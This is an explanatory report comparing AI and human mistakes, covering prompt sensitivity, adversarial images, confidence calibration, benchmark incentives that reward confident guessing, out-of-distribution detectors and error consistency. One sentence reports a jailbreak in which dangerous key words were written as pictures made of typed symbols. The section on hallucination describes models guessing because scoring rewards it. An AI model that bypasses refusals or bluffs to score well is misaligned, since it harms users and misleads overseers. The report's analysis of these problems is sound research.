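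Average accuracy can also stay steady while the answers to individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, only 73% of the questions had answers that were right in all twelve wordings or wrong in all twelve. For the rest, whether the answer was right depended on the wording. The researchers had used settings that make a model repeat its answer to an identical prompt, so chance variation between runs did not cause the differences.

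*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found the same pattern in a model that could choose "unknown" instead of answering. Testing with a single order of options misstated the model's overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, but reordering the options made it switch between an answer and "unknown" on 7.8% of the questions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the instructions given to models that grade other models' work changed individual verdicts, while overall agreement with human graders stayed similar. An operator deciding a single case needs that answer to be stable, which a stable average does not guarantee.

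Most of these measurements come from small or older models, so they may not apply to the newest ones. Still, *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step also did best when the right answer always came first. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 openly available models and found that no family was consistently the least sensitive to changes in the prompt. Operators can't tell how sensitive a model will be from its maker or size, so they need to test it by rewording their own questions.

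### How far such changes sway people

Adversarial examples affect people too, though much less. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and had them choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They designed the alterations to mislead ten networks at once. Each pixel changed by up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. People could notice the changes, but given time to look, they would generally still name the right animal. For comparison, the researchers also added the same alteration to the picture upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture.

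People made more errors with the matched alteration than with the inverted one. The alterations also swayed them when neither category was right. For example, when the picture showed an aeroplane altered towards "dog", they chose "dog" more often than chance. Two networks not used to design the alterations followed them between 57% and 89% of the time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the extra human errors in this set-up at 4 to 9 percentage points.

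Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. People compared two versions of one picture, such as an omelette altered slightly towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like one. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, people picked the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. This comparison understates the difference between people and the network, because choosing the more cat-like omelette does not require mistaking it for a cat. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

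The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. People learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use their eyes for many tasks besides labelling, and see objects in three dimensions. The brain also has many feedback connections, which most image networks lack, but these connections have little time to act when a person sees an image for only 63 milliseconds.

Researchers agree less about whether people and networks respond to the same features. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that people were making educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. Agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answer options people saw.

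Wording affects people as well. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the phrasing of an opinion poll can drastically change the answers. *SCOPE* (2025) found that several language models favour the first or last option in a list, and compares this to a similar human tendency. Neither work measures the human effect, so comparing its size with the effect on machines is harder than it is for pictures. The tasks also differ, because many people who answer a poll form their opinion on the spot, whereas someone who knows that radiators give off heat will normally choose "heat" wherever it appears in the list.

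### What defences achieve and what they cost

The main defence for image networks is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. In the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and his colleagues, this reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%, as one would expect if the effects of noise mostly cancel. These are early results for small pictures and one kind of alteration, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems would resist other kinds. Veerabadran and colleagues cite later evidence that larger training collections and training on several tasks at once also make networks more resistant. Developers still cannot give a mathematical guarantee that a large network will resist such alterations.

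Adversarial training takes extra computing because developers have to keep producing new altered pictures as the network changes. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, this happens because the defence works by stopping a network from using patterns that are informative but fragile. The loss isn't inevitable, since they also describe tasks on which a network could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and Goodfellow's digit network became slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures after adversarial training.

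For language models, some remedies need no retraining. Su and colleagues raised one small model's MMLU score by 14.2 points by stating in the prompt which separator they were using. Training on many phrasings has limits. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions still do worse with valid phrasings that are new to them.

Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers. With the radiator question, the four orders would produce four different answers, which would at least warn the operator that something was wrong. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders would put "heat" clearly ahead. Running all four orders takes four times as much computing, and it protects only against the kinds of change that the operator thinks to test.

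## Wrong answers given without warning

A worn bearing runs hot, and a colleague who lacks the knowledge for a task often says so. Schneier and Sanders write that someone who makes calculus mistakes will probably also answer "I don't know" to some calculus questions. They argue that AI mistakes come without this sign, because a language model's answers sound just as confident when they are completely wrong as when they are right.

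An image classifier cannot output "I don't know" unless its developers add that option. It calculates a score for each category in its training data, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. A network trained on cows and camels divides that 100% between "cow" and "camel" even if the picture shows a tractor. It does the same amount of arithmetic for the tractor as for a cow, so it responds just as quickly, whereas a puzzled person would hesitate. The only sign of a problem is the percentage for the top category, which researchers call the model's confidence.

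### Measuring confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. To check this, testers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented answers.

| Average confidence | Number of answers | Share right | Gap |
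|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 500 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 13 points, usually written as 0.13. This model is overconfident in every bin, but an underconfident model could have the same ECE, because only the size of each gap counts.

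A low ECE doesn't tell an operator which answers to check. The model in the table is right 68% of the time overall. If it attached 68% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the operator find the mistakes. To be useful for that, confidence needs to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it with the AUC, which Zech and colleagues used for X-rays. Here, the AUC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is about 0.65 for the answers in the table, and guessing would give 0.5.

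Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks made fewer mistakes than older ones but were less well calibrated.

### Growing surer far from the training data

In a common type of network, confidence eventually approaches 100% as inputs become stranger, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between those two states, each category's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

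Suppose someone multiplies every value in an input by a growing number α, so that the input moves away from the training data in a straight line. Beyond some distance, no unit switches any more. The gap between the highest score and the next is then

gap = α·d + c

where d is the rate at which the leading score pulls ahead and c is a constant that soon stops mattering. With two categories, softmax turns the gap into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). If d is 2 and c is zero, the gap at α = 1 is 2, which gives 88% confidence. Five times as far out, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The network has seen nothing like the distant input. It has only extended a straight line beyond the last training example.

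The proof requires that no two categories' scores rise at exactly the same rate, and Hein and colleagues consider such a tie hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so they tested pictures of random noise on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They multiplied the pixel values, typically by a factor of about eight, until the network reached 99.9% confidence, and then cut the values back to the permitted range. The network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of these pictures.

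Some learned systems become less confident when an input is unfamiliar, as an operator would hope. A radial basis function network scores an input by how close it is to stored examples. Hein and colleagues proved that when an input is far from all of these examples, the network divides its confidence almost equally among the categories.

### What confidence means in a language model

The proof does not cover current language models, which include other kinds of calculation. People also use "confidence" to mean several different things when they discuss these models. It can mean the probability a model assigns to each possible continuation of a text. On a multiple-choice question, for example, software can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. It can also mean a statement the model makes, such as "I am 90% sure", but the model generates that sentence like any other text, and the figure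 may not match the probability it assigned. Or it can mean a reader's impression of how likely the answer is to be right, which the reader usually forms without seeing any probability.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to their answers with readers' impressions of how likely those answers were to be right. They recruited 301 people online and gave each 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. For each question, participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

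The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

For 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations at different lengths and open each one with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words.

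To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's probability, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which it did. Readers' estimates were better calibrated in this subset, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The size of the gap might be different for experts, who could notice more in the explanations, and for newer models, which may write differently.

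### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident false statements to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Models often finish this stage with well-calibrated probabilities, as GPT-4 did on multiple-choice questions, but later training can make the calibration worse.

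Even a calibrated model will make up facts at this stage. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one that never appeared. If a person's birthday never appeared, the model has learned what a birthday looks like but has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones. It will usually produce a date anyway, because the training text usually gives one. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The result applies to facts that follow no pattern. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it many times.

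Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that false answers are not inevitable. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers also use human ratings to train models, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to cautious ones.

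Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and with 90% it costs 9. Some national exams discourage guessing in the same way. Students bluff in exams without such a penalty too, but Kalai and colleagues point out that people also learn the value of expressing uncertainty outside school.

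The same incentive affects which improvements developers adopt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models and tested a safeguard in which a model answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both wrong answers and accuracy scores for every model, so a developer who judged only by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below the zero they would have received for declining every question.

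The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but not how models would behave if developers trained them under the new scoring. Users also seldom state a penalty when they ask a question.

### Signs of ignorance in recent models

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) found that models tended to state higher confidence when they were right than when they were wrong. On one set of tasks, the AUC for predicting errors from stated confidence ranged from 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 0.5 is chance. On two other sets, it was between 0.62 and 0.75. The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, of 0.025 on the first set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.39 on one of the others.

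Calibration also differs widely between models on the same questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error was 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separately examined the answers in which models expressed the most confidence, which operators are least likely to check. On these answers, the gap between confidence and accuracy was less than one percentage point for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 points for Gemini 3.1. The study judged high confidence unsafe to rely on for most of the models it tested.

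Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests them on 6,000 questions across 42 topics and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. In an early round, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and scored 20. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of the questions, which is about 86% of those it did not answer correctly.

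The October results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) include models that decline to answer far more often. When Gemini 4 Argon did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on about 22%. An operator who wants as many answers as possible might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, and one who cannot check them might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from April.

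A model can have a low rate of wrong answers without knowing much. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. An operator also needs to know how many questions a model answers correctly.

### Recalibration and declining to answer

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all of a model's scores by one number, chosen so that the confidence fits examples kept out of training. With two possible answers, dividing by 2 shrinks a gap of 2 between their scores to 1 and lowers the confidence from 88% to 73%. The highest score is still the highest, so the model gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. The repair fails on inputs far from the training data, where a gap of 20 shrinks to 10 and the confidence is still 99.995%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier tests in which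 distribution shift worsened both accuracy and calibration.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* used past experience to adjust language models' confidence. On the first set of tasks, the adjustment made Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence match its accuracy much more closely, reducing its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.117 to 0.019. However, its confidence became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUC rising from 0.785 to 0.812.

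With better discrimination, an operator could accept only answers above some confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person. Researchers describe the result by its coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. For the 1,000 invented answers above, accepting everything gives 100% coverage and 32% risk. Dropping the lowest bin gives 80% coverage and 27.5% risk. Keeping only the top bin gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, but it also rejects 280 of the 680 right answers.

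The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 gives two data points for each model. The figures in the table are calculated from their published scores, so rounding may have shifted them by a point or two.

| Model | Coverage | Risk | Coverage with safeguard | Risk with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
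| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

A model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes this check, which is one reason a substantial risk remains. Confidence thresholds can lower the risk further, but they also discard many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and gives an example in which reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on who handles the rejected questions and how much harm a mistake would do.

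A system that controls a machine can sometimes gather more information instead of declining to answer. The National Academies report describes a vehicle whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The vehicle can slow down and move closer so that the cameras may recognise the object, but only if the software detects its own uncertainty.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data before anyone relies on the answer. The simplest detector rejects any input for which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues tried this with their CIFAR-10 network. Its confidence averaged 95% on ordinary test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained on. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the ordinary pictures also let through 78% of the house numbers.

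They then trained a network on random noise as well as ordinary pictures, and penalised it for being confident about the noise. During training, they also searched for small changes to the noise that would raise the network's confidence, much as adversarial training does. The new network's average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and the threshold let through only 12% of them. It made no more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the original network.

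But the extra training did not help with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories. Average confidence on these pictures was 76% before and after, and 71% of them still passed the threshold. Noise looks very different from a photograph, so a network can learn to reject it without learning anything about unfamiliar objects in ordinary scenes. These results are for small networks from 2018, and current detectors may do better, but the results show that success on one kind of unfamiliar input may not carry over to another.

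The National Academies report explains why a detector can share the blind spot it is supposed to guard against. Most detectors compare a new input with the training data using features that a network has learned, and the network learns only the features its training task requires. If the cow-and-camel network has learned to represent grass and sand but little about animals, a horse on grass will have much the same features as a cow on grass, and the detector will not flag it. More varied training data make this less likely, but developers cannot be sure that the data vary in every way that will matter later.

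A temperature sensor on a bearing avoids this problem because it works independently of the bearing. Some checks on learned systems can be independent too. A driver-assistance system meant only for motorways in good weather can use satellite positioning to confirm that it is on a motorway, and camera errors will not affect that check. But it may still need a camera and a learned model to detect fog, and the National Academies report warns that this detector will make its own errors. If the detector misses fog, the system could keep driving in it.

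## Which cases people and models get wrong

An operator who gets no warning from a model could still check the kinds of answers most likely to be wrong, as supervisors do when they reread a colleague's difficult files. In their January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders argue that this works badly for AI. They write that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and in clusters, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others. A language model's mistakes come at seemingly random times and are spread more evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

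If AI errors could occur anywhere, many familiar safeguards will not transfer to AI, because they target known human weaknesses. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one.

The claim that models' errors are scattered across subjects is too strong for at least some current models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on structured questions, with the remaining errors concentrated in Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in the light of new evidence) and in topics on which scientific knowledge is still changing. A teacher might expect students to struggle with the same things. The test covered one field and used multiple-choice questions, so it can't rule out scattered errors elsewhere.

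### Measuring shared errors

Accuracy can't show whether a model fails on the same cases as people, because two decision-makers can each get 95% of cases right and fail on entirely different ones. The share of cases on which they agree is also misleading, because those two would still agree on 90% of cases.

Error consistency corrects for this. It measures how far two decision-makers err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, and researchers write it as κ (kappa):

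κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they instead agree on 85%, κ is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. κ is 1 when the classifiers err on exactly the same cases, 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less.

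Even a κ of 0.17 makes a practical difference. In this example, both classifiers are wrong on 2.5% of cases instead of the 1% expected by chance, so a second opinion would also be wrong on a quarter of the first classifier's mistakes instead of a tenth. κ doesn't depend on which wrong answer each classifier gives, so they count as agreeing even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a truck.

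### Pictures that people and networks misread

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with sixteen convolutional networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, as in the earlier work on texture. For these pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, reached 0.080, so years of rising accuracy had not made the errors more human-like.

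The table shows what these values would mean if each person and model were right 90% of the time. The probability that both members of a pair are wrong would then be 0.01 + 0.09κ.

| Pair | κ | Both wrong | Share of one's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 1.6% | 16% |
| Two people | 0.331 | 4.0% | 40% |

Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but less human-like ones on ordinary photographs. The networks got much the same pictures wrong as one another. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. Similar errors would not have proved that they use the same strategy, because different strategies can produce the same output.

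A year later, a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collected 85,120 answers from 90 people and tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, blurred images and images with added noise. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets, but people and models still failed on different pictures. Larger training collections often made a model's errors more like people's, though not on every set.

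Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from 2021 because averaging over all distortions mixes slightly blurred pictures with pictures that nobody can recognise. They placed 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at a particular strength, on one scale by how much each lowered human accuracy. To calculate this, they transformed the accuracy figures to spread out values close to 100%, then divided the drop in accuracy by how much accuracy normally varies on undistorted pictures. Finally, they sorted the conditions into groups and excluded the most extreme, where people were only guessing.

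People agreed most about which pictures were hard when the distortion was mild. Several people often gave the same wrong answer for a slightly distorted picture, and models made some of the same mistakes. Under severe distortion, errors varied more from person to person. Xu and colleagues therefore divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people under the same distortion. Their measure combined κ with how often two decision-makers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

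Of the 31 models, vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. Most of these were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Vision transformers, which apply the design behind most language models to patches of a picture, were less human-like than convolutional networks under mild distortion but more human-like under severe distortion. The paper's abstract and detailed results both report this pattern, though its introduction reverses it. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other.

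Under mild distortion, the vision transformers made the least human-like errors even though they were often more accurate, so a better test score was again a poor guide to where a model would fail. The comparison does not show that captions made the vision-language models more human-like, because the groups also differed in their training data. All the models are older and simpler than current systems that can discuss a picture.

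### Difficulty for people and for language models

Language models fail more often on examples that people consider harder, at least within a single kind of task. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The researchers asked people to estimate how likely a person was to fail at each example, and found simple features that matched the estimates, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. In almost every case, models got fewer answers right as difficulty, measured by these features, rose.

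But the models also got easy questions wrong. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones. Science was an exception, where GPT-4's answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models also declined to answer less often, but they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that older models had avoided.

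A supervisor who checks only a model's answers to hard questions can miss more than half of its mistakes, even if the error rate is highest on those questions. Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions with a 5% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 40% error rate. It makes 40 mistakes on the hard questions, which the supervisor checks, and 45 on the easy ones, which the supervisor doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, and none that reason at length or use outside tools, which can change results, especially on sums and anagrams. Their finding that errors rise steadily with difficulty is still evidence against the broadest version of Schneier and Sanders's claim, because such errors are not spread evenly.

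### Errors that follow how common a text is

Some mistakes that baffle people are predictable if you know that a language model learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that such a model would do better when the correct answer is a common sort of text, even when the task has nothing to do with how common the text is. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

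When GPT-4 had to decode messages by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it succeeded 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% if it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. A person following the procedure letter by letter might be slower with a strange sentence, but would have little reason to replace it with a familiar one.

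The effect resembles combining evidence from the decoding with evidence from how common each sentence is. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a more familiar one by 20 to 1, but the familiar sentence is 100 times as common in the training text. Together, these favour the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. This simplified picture of the model shows how a fluent, sensible-looking answer can displace the correct one. A conventional decoding program's output would not depend on how common each sentence was.

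Models can also fail at a rare version of a task when they get the common version right. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear in internet text more than a hundred times as often as those that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it gave 457.6, although the answer is 490.2. A pupil with pencil and paper would find the two calculations about equally hard, because they take the same steps.

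McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the models would make some errors, so the figures do not describe everyday accuracy. The models date from 2023, and the size of the effect in current models may be very different. The work remains useful because the researchers predicted these failures before testing for them, using a rule that has little to do with what people find hard. The rule suggests that an operator should be more careful when the right answer is unusual, such as a rare surname in a list of common ones.

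### Jagged performance in current models

Researchers call a model's performance jagged when the model fails at tasks people find easy but succeeds at tasks people find hard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem for users, who may get a correct answer to one question and a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The model's average quality is therefore of limited use to someone who can't find out where it is reliable.

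Models can do far worse than people on pictures that must be looked at repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 17 tasks, such as counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial view or following a tangled rope from end to end. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and scored zero on 11 of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, got 3.5%. Letting the models reason for longer barely helped.

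The researchers designed the pictures so that no short description would contain the answer. A person can keep looking back at the rope, whereas these models convert the picture once into a fixed sequence of numbers and reason from that. They could in principle shift their attention within the sequence, but their errors suggest that they often didn't do so effectively. Some stopped counting partway through the picture, and some guessed where a path ended without following it. When comparing shapes or lengths, they could rely on what is usually true instead of measuring.

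Coding agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%. They often failed to notice when those programs had misread a realistic picture, because checking the result required the same visual skill. With only five questions per task, individual task scores are rough, but the overall gap is far too large to be due to chance. The tasks target one suspected weakness, so the results do not show how the models handle pictures in general. Newer models have also appeared since July 2026.

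This unevenness extends to robots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index survey for that year, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while software agents' scores keep rising.

Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. Sums with more carried digits are harder for both people and models. Across different tasks, though, what people find harder may be easier for a model. For example, a model can solve graduate-level science questions but fail to count fields. An operator can therefore use human difficulty to judge which of two sums a model is more likely to get wrong, but cannot infer from a model's success at physics that it can follow a wiring diagram.

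### Human-like errors and unequal tests

Many model errors resemble human ones. People reason better or worse depending on what a problem is about, even when its logic stays the same, which psychologists call a content effect. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found something similar in both people and language models on everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word could raise or lower accuracy for both, and the resulting inconsistencies were alike. Human participants who saw a problem twice were only moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.60 between their accuracy the first and second time. The paper notes that some participants may have secretly used a language model, which would make people and models look more alike than they are.

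Schneier and Sanders give further examples of models making humanlike errors. A model may name a familiar place, such as America, when the question concerns a less familiar one, which they compare to people's tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind first. Some models also remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. Other errors have no human parallel. Researchers got one model to answer dangerous questions by writing the key words as pictures made of typed symbols, a trick that would not make a person more willing to help.

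Comparisons can also exaggerate a difference by testing people and machines under unequal conditions, as the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction lowered people's success by 71 percentage points on average, but computer models' success by only 14. Ullman and colleagues inferred that people depend on features the models do not use. However, they had chosen the pictures at the point where people fail. With pictures chosen at the point where a machine fails, a neural network's success fell fairly sharply and people's only slightly.

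Unequal conditions can favour the machine as well. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, point out that a model usually learns from its training data how common each category is, while researchers often don't tell human participants. The claim that networks exceeded human accuracy in 2021 also rests on a test in which people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. Geirhos and colleagues limited the time because most of their networks process a picture in a single pass, but people might have done better with more time. Zhang and colleagues' participants had no such limit, so time pressure can't explain the large gap in that test.

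### Training models toward human judgements

Schneier and Sanders suggest making mistakes more human-like by penalising a model more during training for errors that make less sense to people. Zhou and colleagues propose rewarding models for failing mainly on questions that people also find hard. So far, the clearer gains have been in robustness to altered inputs. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues as evidence that bringing image models closer to human judgements makes them more robust. However, a more robust model may still fail on different pictures than people do.

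Making a network resemble people in one respect can make it less like them in another. In the 2021 study, networks with more adversarial training, the defence against deliberately altered pictures, relied more on shape, as people do. They also became more vulnerable to random damage, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. Xu and colleagues found no significant drop in people's accuracy on the same rotated pictures, though only four people saw each condition.

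Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors are easier to predict and that people will find them more acceptable, but a human checker is also more likely to make the same errors. By the figures in the table above, a person would repeat 16% of the network's errors and 40% of another person's. A hospital that uses a model as a second reader may therefore prefer one that fails differently from its doctors, provided that the doctors can recognise the model's mistakes.

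### Random errors and errors that only look random

Some model errors vary by chance. Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on a task that automated part of medical assessment. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run, so a single trial could have placed them among the best.

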